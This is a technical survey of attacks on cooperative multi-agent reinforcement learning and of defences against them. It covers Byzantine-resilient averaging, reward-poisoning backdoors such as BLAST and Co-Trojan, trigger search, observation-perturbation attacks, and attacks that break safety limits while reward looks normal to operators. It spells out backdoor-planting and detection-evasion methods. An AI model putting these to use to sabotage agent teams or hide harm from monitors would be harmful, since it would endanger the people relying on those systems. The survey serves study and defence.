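A larger team protects the agents better here than in the consensus attack because the honest agents' updates continue to outweigh the attacker's. Ma and colleagues prove that an attack in only the last round can lower the team's performance, under conditions that include a single local step per round. The largest drop they guarantee shrinks as 1/n² for n agents. But this limit would not apply to an attacker who could submit any parameters. If 99 honest agents submit 0 for some parameter, a single submission of 1,000 moves the average to 10.

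One defence is to give better policies more weight. The coordinator runs each submitted policy for 10 episodes and weights it by its average reward. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, also proposes crediting agents for performance. In tests with two agents, the defence reduced the harm on three of the four tasks but failed on HalfCheetah, a more complex running task. The rule divides each policy's average reward by the sum of all the averages, so when the averages are negative, worse policies get more weight. If two policies average −100 and −50, the first gets two-thirds of the weight. Ma and colleagues do not examine whether this explains the failure on HalfCheetah. The coordinator also needs its own access to the task, which may be unavailable when privacy is the reason for using federated learning.

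### Discarding extreme values

Agents without a coordinator can protect themselves by discarding outliers. An agent that expects at most H dishonest neighbours sorts the values it receives for each parameter, discards the H largest and the H smallest, and averages the rest. In the example with estimates of 0, 0 and 10, the agents would discard the 10 and one of the zeros, and stay at 0.

This *trimmed mean* keeps each parameter within bounds, but it can distort estimates that depend on several parameters at once. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states that occur equally often. Three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They estimate the team's average reward with two parameters, one for the reward in state 0 and one for the difference between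 the states. The correct values are 2 and −4, but a fourth agent always sends 5 and −10.

For the first parameter, the agents discard the 5 along with the lowest honest value, so their average is too high. For the second, they discard the −10 along with the highest honest value, so their average is too low. Each error also shifts the correction that the agents make to the other parameter. In the simulation by Figura and colleagues, the estimate for state 0 rose above all three honest agents' rewards. Setting the average update to zero gives the long-run estimates, here alongside those for a second defence, projection:

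| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' own rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| True average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate with trimmed means | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Estimate with projection and the same trimming | 2.5 | −2.5 |

### Reducing each message to one number

The projection method relies on a fact about honest updates. In a linear model, all the agents describe the current state by the same list of features φ, and an honest local update can only move the parameters along φ. How far it moves them depends on a single number, the agent's estimation error. Agent i can therefore reduce a neighbour's whole message to

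eᵢⱼ = φᵀ(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α‖φ‖²)

and ignore everything else in it. It then discards the H largest and the H smallest of these numbers, averages the rest, and updates its own parameters along φ by that amount. The calculation for the reward parameters is the same. A dishonest agent may send a thousand false parameters, but only one number per model affects the receiver at each step.

In the example, this keeps the estimate for state 0 within the honest agents' range, at 2.5 instead of 3.5. Some bias remains because the attacker still causes the agents to discard an honest value from one side.

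The calculation also shows that the averaging method provides little privacy. If two agents have the same estimate, eᵢⱼ for the reward model equals the neighbour's error, and adding their common estimate gives the neighbour's reward. When robot 1 moved its estimate from 3.5 to 3.65 with α = 0.1, robot 2 could infer an error of 1.5 and a reward of 5.

Figura and colleagues consider Byzantine agents, which can send different false values to each neighbour and take any action. They prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value with probability 1 if each honest agent has at most H Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust. If the Byzantine agents' policies also eventually stop changing, the honest agents' policies converge to somewhere near a local maximum of their own average reward. That maximum depends on how the Byzantine agents behave, because filtering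 messages cannot prevent harmful actions, such as a dishonest robot blocking a crossing.

A network is (2H + 1)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one agent in one of them has at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside its own group. Otherwise, two groups might each discard the other's values as extreme and never agree. Of 2H + 1 outside neighbours, at most H are Byzantine, which leaves at least H + 1 honest ones. If their values are all higher than those in the agent's own group, trimming discards at most H of them, so at least one gets through. Trimmed-mean methods for actor-critic learning often rely on the same condition. Even if every agent can talk to every other, tolerating one Byzantine agent requires at least five agents in total, and tolerating two requires at least nine.

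Checking the condition is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient for all networks. A direct check involves about 28,500 pairs of groups for 10 agents and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 40 agents. This difficulty matters most for networks that change or that nobody designed to be robust, since a designer can build a network that is known to meet the condition.

Neither method guarantees the result the agents would have reached without an attack. This is difficult partly because of the number of parameters. Even when agents only want to agree on the average of fixed lists of numbers, completely removing the influence of Byzantine agents requires a number of honest agents proportional to the number of Byzantine agents times the length of the lists. With two Byzantine agents and 1,000 parameters, that means thousands of honest agents.

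### Comparing copies of a message

Two methods from 2026 do recover the attack-free result, but against a weaker attacker. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every agent is honest and that an attacker can alter or drop at most F transmissions per time step. Their method, FRAC-MARL, published in September 2026, adds a second round of communication to the consensus method:

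1. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours.
2. Each agent relays what it has received to its own neighbours.
3. Each agent counts matching copies of every other agent's parameters and accepts a version only if enough copies agree.
4. It averages the accepted parameters with its own.

Suppose F = 1 and two agents have three routes between them, where a route is either a direct link or a shared neighbour. Each agent accepts a message after receiving two matching copies. The attacker can spoil only one of the three true copies, so the other two still match and the agent accepts the true message. The attacker can also produce only one false copy, which is too few for the agent to accept a false message.

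In general, two agents need r routes between them, with r greater than 2F, and accept a message after receiving r − F matching copies. The network must be *(r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant*. This means that every pair of agents has either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1, and that the pairs with at least r routes link the whole network together.

The gap between the two numbers keeps the averaging symmetric. With F = 1 and only two routes, an attacker could spoil a copy in one direction, so that only one of two agents accepts the other's parameters. Some agents' rewards would then count for more than others', which would bias the team's estimates even if every accepted message were true. The agent that skips the averaging step exploits an extreme form of this imbalance, since it ignores the other agents' parameters while they still use its own. Trimming can also cause an imbalance, because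 each agent chooses for itself which values to discard.

Lee and Panagou prove that, with linear estimates, the value and reward parameters for any fixed policy converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. The policies converge to a point where a team could also settle without an attack, though there may be several such points. The result holds however the attacker changes its behaviour over time, as long as it corrupts at most F transmissions per step.

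Checking redundancy takes on the order of n³ operations for n agents, or about 64,000 for 40 agents. If A is the table that marks which agents are linked, A² + A gives the number of routes of one or two links between each pair. A simple search then shows whether the well-connected pairs link the whole network.

The networks need many links. Lee and Panagou build the networks by choosing r core agents and linking each one to every other agent. For 10 agents, this uses 24 of the 45 possible links when F is 1 and 35 when F is 2. Relaying also adds traffic, because an agent with nine neighbours passes nine sets of parameters to each of them.

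In the main experiment, 10 simulated robots learned to form a circle around a landmark over 10,000 episodes, with five random seeds. The attacker corrupted one or two links to the first robot at a time. FRAC-MARL matched the rewards of the attack-free team in both cases, while trimmed means, projection and the undefended method all settled at lower rewards. The communication networks also met the robustness condition for the projection method, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The theorem does not cover this result because the robots used neural networks. The projection method also loses some of its advantage with neural networks, because its simple projection needs features that all agents share. The implementation therefore used trimmed means for the hidden layers.

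*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) had already applied the idea to agents that keep a table of Q-values. Each agent moves its value for the current state and action towards its own observed cost and the values it has accepted from others. All the agents' tables converge to the correct Q-values for the team's average cost if every state and action keeps recurring.

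The Q-learning version faces a stronger attacker, who can corrupt F links in both directions in each communication round. In the first round, up to 2F agents may receive a false value and relay it. In the second, the attacker can add F more false copies. An agent may therefore receive up to 3F false copies, so it accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 matching copies. The network must be (6F + 1, 0)-redundant. Under the same construction, this requires 42 of the 45 possible links for 10 agents and F = 1.

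Lee and Panagou tested their method on 10 robots that had to complete six tasks in sequence, each with the lowest-cost suitable pair. Every robot knew only its own costs. The attacker corrupted one randomly chosen link in each round and inserted values of 10,000, while true costs were between 0 and 50. The robots chose the best pair for all six tasks with Lee and Panagou's method, but chose the wrong pair for four of them with a trimmed-mean method. False values can therefore lead to wrong decisions when trimming leaves the averaging unbalanced, even if they are so extreme that trimming should easily remove them.

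### Why a lying agent is harder to handle than a corrupted link

Comparing copies of a message shows whether it changed after it was sent, but not whether its contents are true. If a dishonest agent sends the same false parameters to everyone, honest neighbours relay them unchanged and all the copies match. The agent in the 2021 attack by Figura and colleagues does this, so FRAC-MARL would accept its messages.

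Lee and Panagou cite a 2024 result by Hairi and colleagues that finding the exact solution is generally impossible with Byzantine agents. Rewards are private, so agents cannot check each other's reports. Suppose two agents report rewards of 0 and a third reports 10. The correct average is 3.3 if all three are honest, but if the third is lying, the average for the honest agents is 0. The messages are identical in both cases, so no rule for combining them can be right in both. A trimmed mean gives 0 either way, which protects the team from a liar but also ignores an honest agent whose situation is different.

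If all the agents are honest, they could instead attach a cryptographic code to each message so that the receiver could detect any change made on the way. This would not require several routes between agents, but it could not replace messages that an attacker has dropped. Lee and Panagou do not include such codes in their experiments.

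## Can altered rewards plant a hidden trigger in a team?

In simulated games, an attacker who falsifies rewards during training can plant a trigger that later makes a whole team fail. The attacker may need to retrain only one agent. A policy with such a *backdoor* plays normally until the trigger appears and then plays badly. A tester has a fair chance of noticing ordinary reward poisoning because it affects the agents' behavior all the time, but won't notice a backdoor unless they happen to produce the trigger.

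### How false rewards create a trigger

The attacker leaves most training episodes alone. In the others, it makes the trigger appear and falsifies the rewards that follow. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this by reversing the reward:

r′ = R_max + R_min − R

where R is the true reward, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. At the robots' crossing, rewards run from −10 to 5. Suppose the trigger is a cyclist who circles twice in front of robot 1. After that, crossing promptly earns the robot −10 and colliding earns it 5. Its network receives different inputs with and without the cyclist, so it can learn to avoid collisions normally and to cause them after the trigger. The reversed rewards stay within the usual range, which limits the damage to the robot's normal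 play.

This attacker needs access to training. A company might outsource training to a contractor who plants the backdoor, or a participant in a shared system might retrain its own agent and put it in the team.

Teams add two difficulties for the attacker. Each agent sees only part of the state, so robot 2 may never see the cyclist. And if only robot 1 has the backdoor, the other agents may make up for its bad play.

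### From poisoning every agent to poisoning one

Chen, Zheng and Gong developed MARNet, the first backdoor attack on cooperative agents. It avoids the second difficulty by poisoning the whole team. According to *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a separately trained expert model picks the worst action for each agent that observes the trigger, and the attacker changes the team reward to encourage that action.

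A false team reward spreads easily among agents trained by *value decomposition*, the approach used in most of the experiments below. The simplest such method, VDN (value-decomposition networks), adds the agents' Q-values to get the team's. QMIX replaces the sum with a network in which raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's. In both methods, each agent can choose its own highest-valued action. Suppose the two robots' Q-values are 3 and 2, and a false reward implies that the total should be 9 instead of 5. VDN's update then raises both values, even if only robot 1 saw the trigger.

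One4All, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, plants the backdoor in one agent because poisoning every agent takes more access and leaves more policies for a defender to inspect. The backdoored agent takes a preset harmful action when a distance condition holds.

Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, use a single agent differently. Their adversary is a team member whose own actions trigger backdoors in its team-mates. Since the team-mates may not be watching, the adversary has to learn when a trigger action will affect what they see:

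1. Two networks each turn an observation into a list of numbers. One network stays fixed at random values, and the other learns to match it on observations from normal episodes.
2. The two outputs are close for familiar observations and usually far apart for unusual ones, so the distance between them measures how unusual an observation is.
3. The adversary's trigger policy earns the average distance over its team-mates' next observations, minus a charge for each trigger action. It therefore learns to act rarely and where it will have the most effect.
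4. The team-mates learn to play badly after these unusual observations.

Chen, Qiu and Zhang report that a few trigger actions are enough. The adversary also needs an external signal for when to start, because a team that always failed would never pass a test. Fang and colleagues describe this attack as targeting one backdoored agent, but the team-mates also learn the harmful behaviour. A journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), also studies defences.

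### One bad agent among clean ones

The attack by Yu and colleagues and its successor, BLAST, both start with a trained team and retrain one agent while keeping the other agents' policies fixed. The trigger is a short series of movements by an outside unit, such as an enemy soldier in a game, at particular positions relative to the compromised agent. No single observation contains the whole trigger, but the agent can recognise it because its network carries a memory from step to step. The false rewards start when the series is complete and continue for a set number of steps.

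Reversed rewards might teach the agent only to play badly itself while its team-mates carry on. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards it for changing what they do:

1. The attacker runs the simulator for one step with the agent's normal action and records what each team-mate would do next.
2. It returns the simulator to the earlier state and repeats the step with the harmful action.
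3. The agent earns a reward for each team-mate whose next action differs between the two runs.

The method counts only the compromised agent's influence on its clean team-mates. It requires a simulator that can go back a step. Chen, Qiu and Zhang had avoided this requirement because it complicates simulation and may be impossible to meet in a real environment.

BLAST keeps the influence term but replaces the reversed reward. Fang and colleagues search recorded play for the step with the lowest team reward and store what each agent observed immediately afterwards. The compromised agent then earns more the closer its team-mates' observations come to that failure. Its full reward after the trigger is

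r = (1 − λ) × r_failure + λ × r_influence

where λ sets the balance. In a test with eight agents trained by VDN, the failure term alone (λ = 0) reduced the team's win rate by 84.4%, the influence term alone (λ = 1) by 16.4%, and an equal mix by 96.7%. Most of the effect therefore comes from steering team-mates towards a bad situation. Merely changing their next actions does much less, probably because the new actions are often just as good.

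### What BLAST achieved

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on three maps of SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents fights enemy units. They inserted the trigger in 2% or 5% of training episodes, and the harmful period lasted 20 or 40 steps. Besides VDN and QMIX they attacked MAPPO, which trains each agent's policy directly with the help of a central value estimate. The table gives the share of games won:

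| Team | Method | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3 agents | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 agents | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 agents | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 agents | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 agents | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 8 agents | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 agents | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
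| 8 agents | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

The attack's success, measured as the relative fall in the win rate, ranges from 81.1% to 100%. Without the trigger, the backdoor lowers the team's win rate by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points, which a buyer who tested only the backdoored team could easily miss. The earlier attack by Yu and colleagues reached 91.6% success against VDN and QMIX and lowered the normal reward by 3.7%.

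In recorded games, the compromised agent left the main fight and moved about within sight of its team-mates. Some team-mates moved to worse positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. Fang and colleagues do not report how often the team would win if one agent simply did nothing. A team of three that loses a fighter loses a third of its strength, so the 0% results may have little to do with the compromised agent's influence on its team-mates. The results with eight agents are better evidence that one agent can mislead the rest.

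In Pursuit, a second environment in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders, VDN and QMIX agents also earned lower rewards in triggered episodes. Most agents' rewards did not recover quickly after the harmful period, because the agents had to get back into position.

Fang and colleagues also tried three detection methods. Activation clustering, which sorts inputs into two groups by the activity they cause in the network's last hidden layer, could not separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones. Spectral signatures, which score each input by how far its internal representation departs from the rest, gave poisoned and clean samples similar scores. BIRD, a method designed for reinforcement learning, reconstructs a possible trigger and checks whether rewards fall abnormally while it is present. It detected the backdoor in two of the nine combinations of map and training method.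 Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the delay between trigger and harm, since all three methods rely on the two occurring together. They did not test a detector that examines whole sequences.

### A backdoor in several pieces

When agents share their policies during training, several dishonest participants can each contribute part of a backdoor. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents one such attack, called Co-Trojan. Each participant trains in its own environment, and then all of them average their action probabilities.

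Gao and colleagues give the motivating example of a maze with an invisible obstacle across the shortest path. An attacker who trained with the whole obstacle would share a policy that takes a conspicuous detour. Instead, one attacker trains with the left half and another with the right half. Each can still get past, so each policy looks almost normal. According to Gao and colleagues, an honest agent that learns from both policies avoids the shortest path even though nothing blocks it.

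The general method describes a state as a list of numbers and finds the directions in which states vary most during normal play. The attackers divide the remaining directions among themselves, and each trains with a partial trigger that changes the state only in its own directions. The full trigger is the average of the partial ones. The theorem states that the averaged policy approximates the intended backdoor policy, under three assumptions:

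- Normal play stays within a fixed distance of zero in the directions that the attackers use.
- Triggers change the state only in those directions, and triggered states have an average length of at most B.
- The backdoor policy is smooth, so moving the state by a distance x changes the action probabilities by at most L × x in total.

Gao and colleagues prove that the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 2LB, which is a weak guarantee. Two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound is informative only if L × B is below 1. Even then, if normal states also have a length of at most B, the full trigger moves the state by at most 2B and changes the intended policy's probabilities by at most 2LB. A shared policy that did not respond to the trigger at all would therefore satisfy the same bound. Adding participants does not tighten the bound. The proof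 also applies the limit on the average length to every individual state.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. On the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, Co-Trojan lowered scores after the trigger about as much as TrojDRL, which puts the whole backdoor in one policy. But Gao and colleagues didn't run a detector on either attack, so their claim that Co-Trojan's separate pieces are harder to detect relies only on the argument that each piece does less harm. The agents also play separate copies of a game, so these results apply to shared training rather than teamwork.

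### Searching for the trigger

A defender with a simulator can look for triggers before using a policy. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat this as a planning problem in which the defender plays the attacker's part. Their method needs no access to the policy's parameters or training data:

1. It builds a tree of possible action sequences for the opponent and simulates how the suspect policy responds.
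2. It scores each sequence by how badly the suspect does.
3. It explores further from the worst-scoring sequences but sometimes tries a random action, so that it doesn't search only one region.
4. It replays the best candidates to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a separate policy to look for triggers. Ant and Humanoid are two-player contests between simulated walking robots. In the network task, a controller connects phones to base stations, and the backdoors vary in how often they respond to their triggers.

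| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, responds often | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. It can miss rare triggers, as the last row shows, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that a policy is clean.

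During use, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's actions with the triggers it has found. When an action is close to a trigger, it simulates variations of the policy's next action a few steps ahead and picks the most promising one. In Humanoid, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won only 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than removing the backdoor. In Ant, the method reached 31.3%, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3%. Replacing an action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in these two tasks but only about 50 in the network task, where it took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

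Chen, Chin and colleagues tested two-player contests, the network controller and Atari games, but no cooperative team. Their search could in principle be used to look for BLAST's trigger by controlling an enemy unit and measuring the whole team's reward. But it covered only 10 steps in Humanoid and the network task, and BLAST's harm builds up over 20 to 40 steps after the trigger, so such a short search might end before the team's reward fell. To find the backdoors of Chen, Qiu and Zhang, the defender would have to suspect a team-mate and search over its actions.

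## How does altering one agent's observations bring down a team?

An attacker who alters one agent's observations can make the whole team fail, because the team's reward depends on what all the agents do together. Suppose two agents each read a number that shows where an object lies. Each goes right if its number is above 0 and left if it is below. The team receives a reward of 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The object is at 0.05, so both go right. An attacker then lowers agent 1's reading by 0.1, to −0.05. Agent 1 goes left and the team's reward falls from 1 to 0, although agent 2 read the correct number and acted as it had learned to.

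Lowering both readings by 0.1 would do no harm, because both agents would go left and still earn 1. The attacker gains by making the agents disagree, which may require tampering with only one of them. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no access to training.

### Choosing the harmful action first

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues believed their 2020 paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to study such attacks on cooperative teams. They used QMIX to train a StarCraft team of two Stalkers and three Zealots to beat an equal force. The attacker could change only one Stalker's observations, each a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

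The simplest attack steers the victim away from its preferred action without controlling which action it takes instead. When the attack used the one-step gradient method, the team won 28.7% of its games. The team won only 3.4% when the victim acted at random, so many of the mistakes caused by the gradient method must have been fairly harmless.

The attacker therefore has to work out which mistake would hurt the team most. QMIX's estimate of the team's value is a poor guide, because QMIX learns it on the assumption that every agent takes its best action. Lin and colleagues split the problem into two stages:

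1. The attacker keeps the four team-mates' policies fixed and trains a harmful policy for the victim by reinforcement learning. This policy earns more when the team earns less. Training it requires running the game with the team but not seeing inside the agents' networks.
2. At each step of a real game, the attacker looks up the action that the harmful policy would take. It then uses the victim's gradients to find a false observation that makes the victim choose this action.

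The second stage is difficult because changing one number often moves every action's Q-value in the same direction. A false health reading, for example, can make every action look worse without changing which looks best. The attack therefore changes two numbers at a time, choosing pairs that raise the target action's Q-value and lower the combined Q-value of the others. It starts with small adjustments and tries larger ones if those fail.

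Some harmful actions are also hard to induce because the victim rates them far below its preferred action. Lin and colleagues added to the first stage a penalty that grows with the square of this difference, so that the harmful policy uses such actions only when they do a lot of damage.

| What determines the victim's actions | Team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, without an attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
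| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action with the lowest QMIX team value | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| The action that the victim rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The harmful policy, controlling the victim directly | 9.35 | 0% |
| False observations that induce the harmful policy's actions | 9.38 | 0% |

False observations did almost as much damage as taking over the victim's controls. Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, though the first figure is 99.8% in their table.

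The harmful policy made the victim leave its team at the start and hide until the others were almost defeated. The victim then walked towards the enemy and usually died too. A victim that always took its lowest-rated action also hid, but it stayed hidden and survived. Occasionally the victim lured team-mates away with it.

The team lost 10.65 points under the harmful policy and 8.9 under random actions alone, so most of the damage did not require such a clever policy. As with the backdoored team of three, the loss of one fighter may explain most of the defeats.

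The changes to the observations were not tiny, adding up to 8.33 on average, or about 0.09 per number if spread evenly. But the attack changes numbers in pairs, so some readings may have been badly wrong. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1, the team still won 81% of its games if the attack aimed for the harmful policy's actions, but only 2% if it aimed for the victim's lowest-rated action. Planning the harm in advance therefore helps only if the attacker can change the observations enough to induce the planned actions.

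Later attacks build on this design. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) trains a policy that chooses the victim and its harmful action in each state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the experiment on the same StarCraft map and reports a larger fall in reward than an earlier attack, labelled FGSMLW, caused. That label appears to refer to a gradient-sign version of Lin and colleagues' attack, which was weaker than their best version.

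### Attacking only a few agents at a few moments

An agent that misbehaves constantly is easy to notice. *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) therefore studies attackers who alter only a few of the agents' actions in each game. These attackers change the actions directly instead of inducing them through false observations.

Earlier methods for single agents used a rule to decide when to attack, such as when the agent's best and worst actions have very different values, and then forced the action with the lowest Q-value. Hu and Zhang show that this can fail because Q-values measure what an action is worth if the agent plays well afterwards, but the attacker may attack again. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions worth 50, 49 and 48. After the action worth 49, one wrong move at the end of the game would lead to −100. After the action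 worth 48, no later mistake can take the total below 0. An attacker who can change two actions should force the one worth 49 and then the wrong final move, but an attacker following the rule would force the one worth 48.

To find such combinations, Hu and Zhang train the attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step it earns

r′ = −r − λ × (number of actions changed)

where r is the team's reward and λ is the price of each change. A higher λ makes the attacker act less often. These are some of the results against StarCraft teams trained with QMIX:

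| Team size | Agents attacked | Steps attacked per game | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One | About 4 of 23 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 8 | One | 5 to 7 of 27 | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 9 | The one large unit | About 4 of 45 | 99.5% | 0–0.1% |
| 9 | Two smaller units | About 16 and 14 of 110 | 99.5% | 48–50% |
| 25 | One | 30 to 45 of 47 to 56 | 98.4% | 68–71% |
| 25 | Five | About 4 each of 58 | 98.4% | 16–19% |

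Timing matters much more here than in Lin and colleagues' experiment. A team can absorb occasional random errors, but not the same number of errors at the worst moments. The team of nine still won 96.8% of the time when its large unit acted randomly in 10% of steps, and the team of 25 won 96.5% of the time when five agents acted randomly in 7% of steps.

The results also suggest that spare agents help a team withstand an attack. Attacking one of 25 fighters for most of the game did far less harm than attacking one of three for four steps. But team size does not reliably predict safety, because the team of nine depended heavily on a single unit.

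An attacker who can only falsify observations might come close to these results, since Lin and colleagues could induce the actions they wanted almost as effectively as with direct control. Hu and Zhang did not test this. Their attacker also needs access to the game and the team's policies in order to train, and Hu and Zhang chose in advance which agents to attack.

### Breaking agreement without knowing the policies

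Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that an attacker who can read and alter agents' observations can do harm without access to their policies, actions or rewards. Their attack, Misalign, relies on agents in the same environment often seeing related things.

The attacker first records the observations of all n agents and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of the others, o₋ᵢ. The training loss is the average squared error:

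L(o) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

During the attack, the network stays fixed. At each step, the attacker looks for the changes δ that make this error as large as possible:

maximise L(o + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

In the opening example, the network would learn that the two readings are always equal. With both at 0.05, the loss is 0, and it stays at 0 if both are lowered by 0.1. Lowering one by 0.1 and raising the other by 0.1 gives −0.05 and 0.15, so each prediction is wrong by 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. The agents then go to different sides. But if the object were at 0.5, the same changes would give 0.4 and 0.6, and both agents would still go right. The attacker can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't know where the agents' decisions change. It can only make the readings disagree, which may or may not change the agents' actions.

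The attacker needs to know how many agents there are, how many numbers each one observes and the range of those numbers. Most experiments trained the network on observations from 5,000 steps. As few as 1,000 steps were often enough, and using up to 100,000 did not consistently improve the attack.

Andam and colleagues tested Misalign on 22 tasks in three groups. They compared it with an imitation attack, which also records the agents' actions and trains a copy of their policies, and with a white-box attack.

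- In ten food-gathering tasks, the attacks did the most damage when all the agents had to act on the food at once. In six of the ten, Misalign or a simpler attack described below matched or beat the imitation attack.
- In six warehouse tasks, where robots fetch shelves, these two attacks did about as well as imitation in all but one. Misalign became more effective as the robots saw more of their surroundings.
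- On five of six StarCraft maps, Misalign beat imitation at many of the attack sizes tested. On two maps, it came close to the white-box attack.

The simpler attack, called Hadamard, adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation without reading any observations. The patterns are at right angles to one another. For two agents with two readings each, they could be (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). In the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, Hadamard consistently beat random noise. It matched or beat Misalign when the agents saw little of their surroundings, because one agent's observations then reveal little about another's. On three StarCraft maps, it was hardly better than noise.

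Misalign can also attack only part of a team, choosing the agents whose observations the network predicts best. It remained strong when it attacked at least half of the team. Choosing Hadamard's victims this way instead of at random reduced the team's reward by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in the food-gathering tasks, and by about 6% in the other two groups of tasks.

Some teams still finished their task but took longer. In one food-gathering task that required everyone to cooperate, changes of up to 0.2 roughly doubled episode length. The largest increase in any of these tasks was 286%, with changes of up to 0.75. A few small attacks made episodes slightly shorter.

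Misalign requires less knowledge than the attack by Lin and colleagues but much wider access. Lin and colleagues needed the victim's network and control over one agent's input, while an attacker using Misalign has to read every agent's observations and alter at least half of them for the attack to work well. Andam and colleagues did not test whether a defender could detect Misalign. The attack increases an error that a defender could measure with a similar network, so it may be easier to notice than the size of its changes suggests.

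*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets coordination. Its attack hides parts of the observations so that two groups of agents stop working together, for example by no longer attacking the same enemy.

### Unsafe behaviour with a normal reward

Some teams learn under safety constraints. Besides the reward, each agent has a safety *cost*, such as a point for every step in which a robot moves a finger too far. The agents try to maximize reward while keeping their expected total cost below a limit. An attacker may want to raise this cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who monitors only task performance does not notice the attack.

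Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proposed two such attacks for single agents. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied them to teams. Both attacks use *critics*, networks that predict the future reward or cost of a joint action:

- The maximum-cost attack looks for false observations that lead the agents to the joint action with the highest predicted cost.
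- The maximum-reward attack does the same with the highest predicted reward.

An attacker can break a safety limit by increasing the reward, because such a limit often works by keeping agents away from their most rewarding actions. Suppose the two delivery robots can earn a reward of 10 by crossing fast, with a safety cost of 1, or 7 by crossing slowly, with a safety cost of 0. With a limit close to 0, they learn to cross slowly. False observations that make them cross fast raise their reward from 7 to 10 and break the limit. If crossing slowly earned more than crossing fast, the maximum-reward attack would not make them speed.

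Zhu and colleagues also developed a new attack, MinMax, which takes the other agents' reactions into account. If one robot speeds up, for instance, the other may brake and prevent a collision. MinMax therefore looks for the attacked agents' actions a_M that solve

max over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

where a_U is the other agents' planned actions, v is a limited change to those actions, and Q is one of the critics. As in Lin and colleagues' attack, a second stage finds false observations that induce the chosen actions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic and MinMax-R the reward critic.

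The main experiment simulated two robotic hands that six agents controlled together. The attacker altered the observations of three agents by up to 0.06 per number. The table shows the average reward followed by the average cost for four training methods:

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66.1 | 497 / 128.8 | 528 / 122.6 | 551 / 117.9 | 538 / 129.8 | 567 / 122.5 |
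| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0.0 | 597 / 0.0 | 624 / 18.6 | 641 / 9.4 | 627 / 21.4 | 653 / 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7.2 | 610 / 8.1 | 630 / 20.8 | 652 / 15.8 | 635 / 26.3 | 661 / 23.6 |
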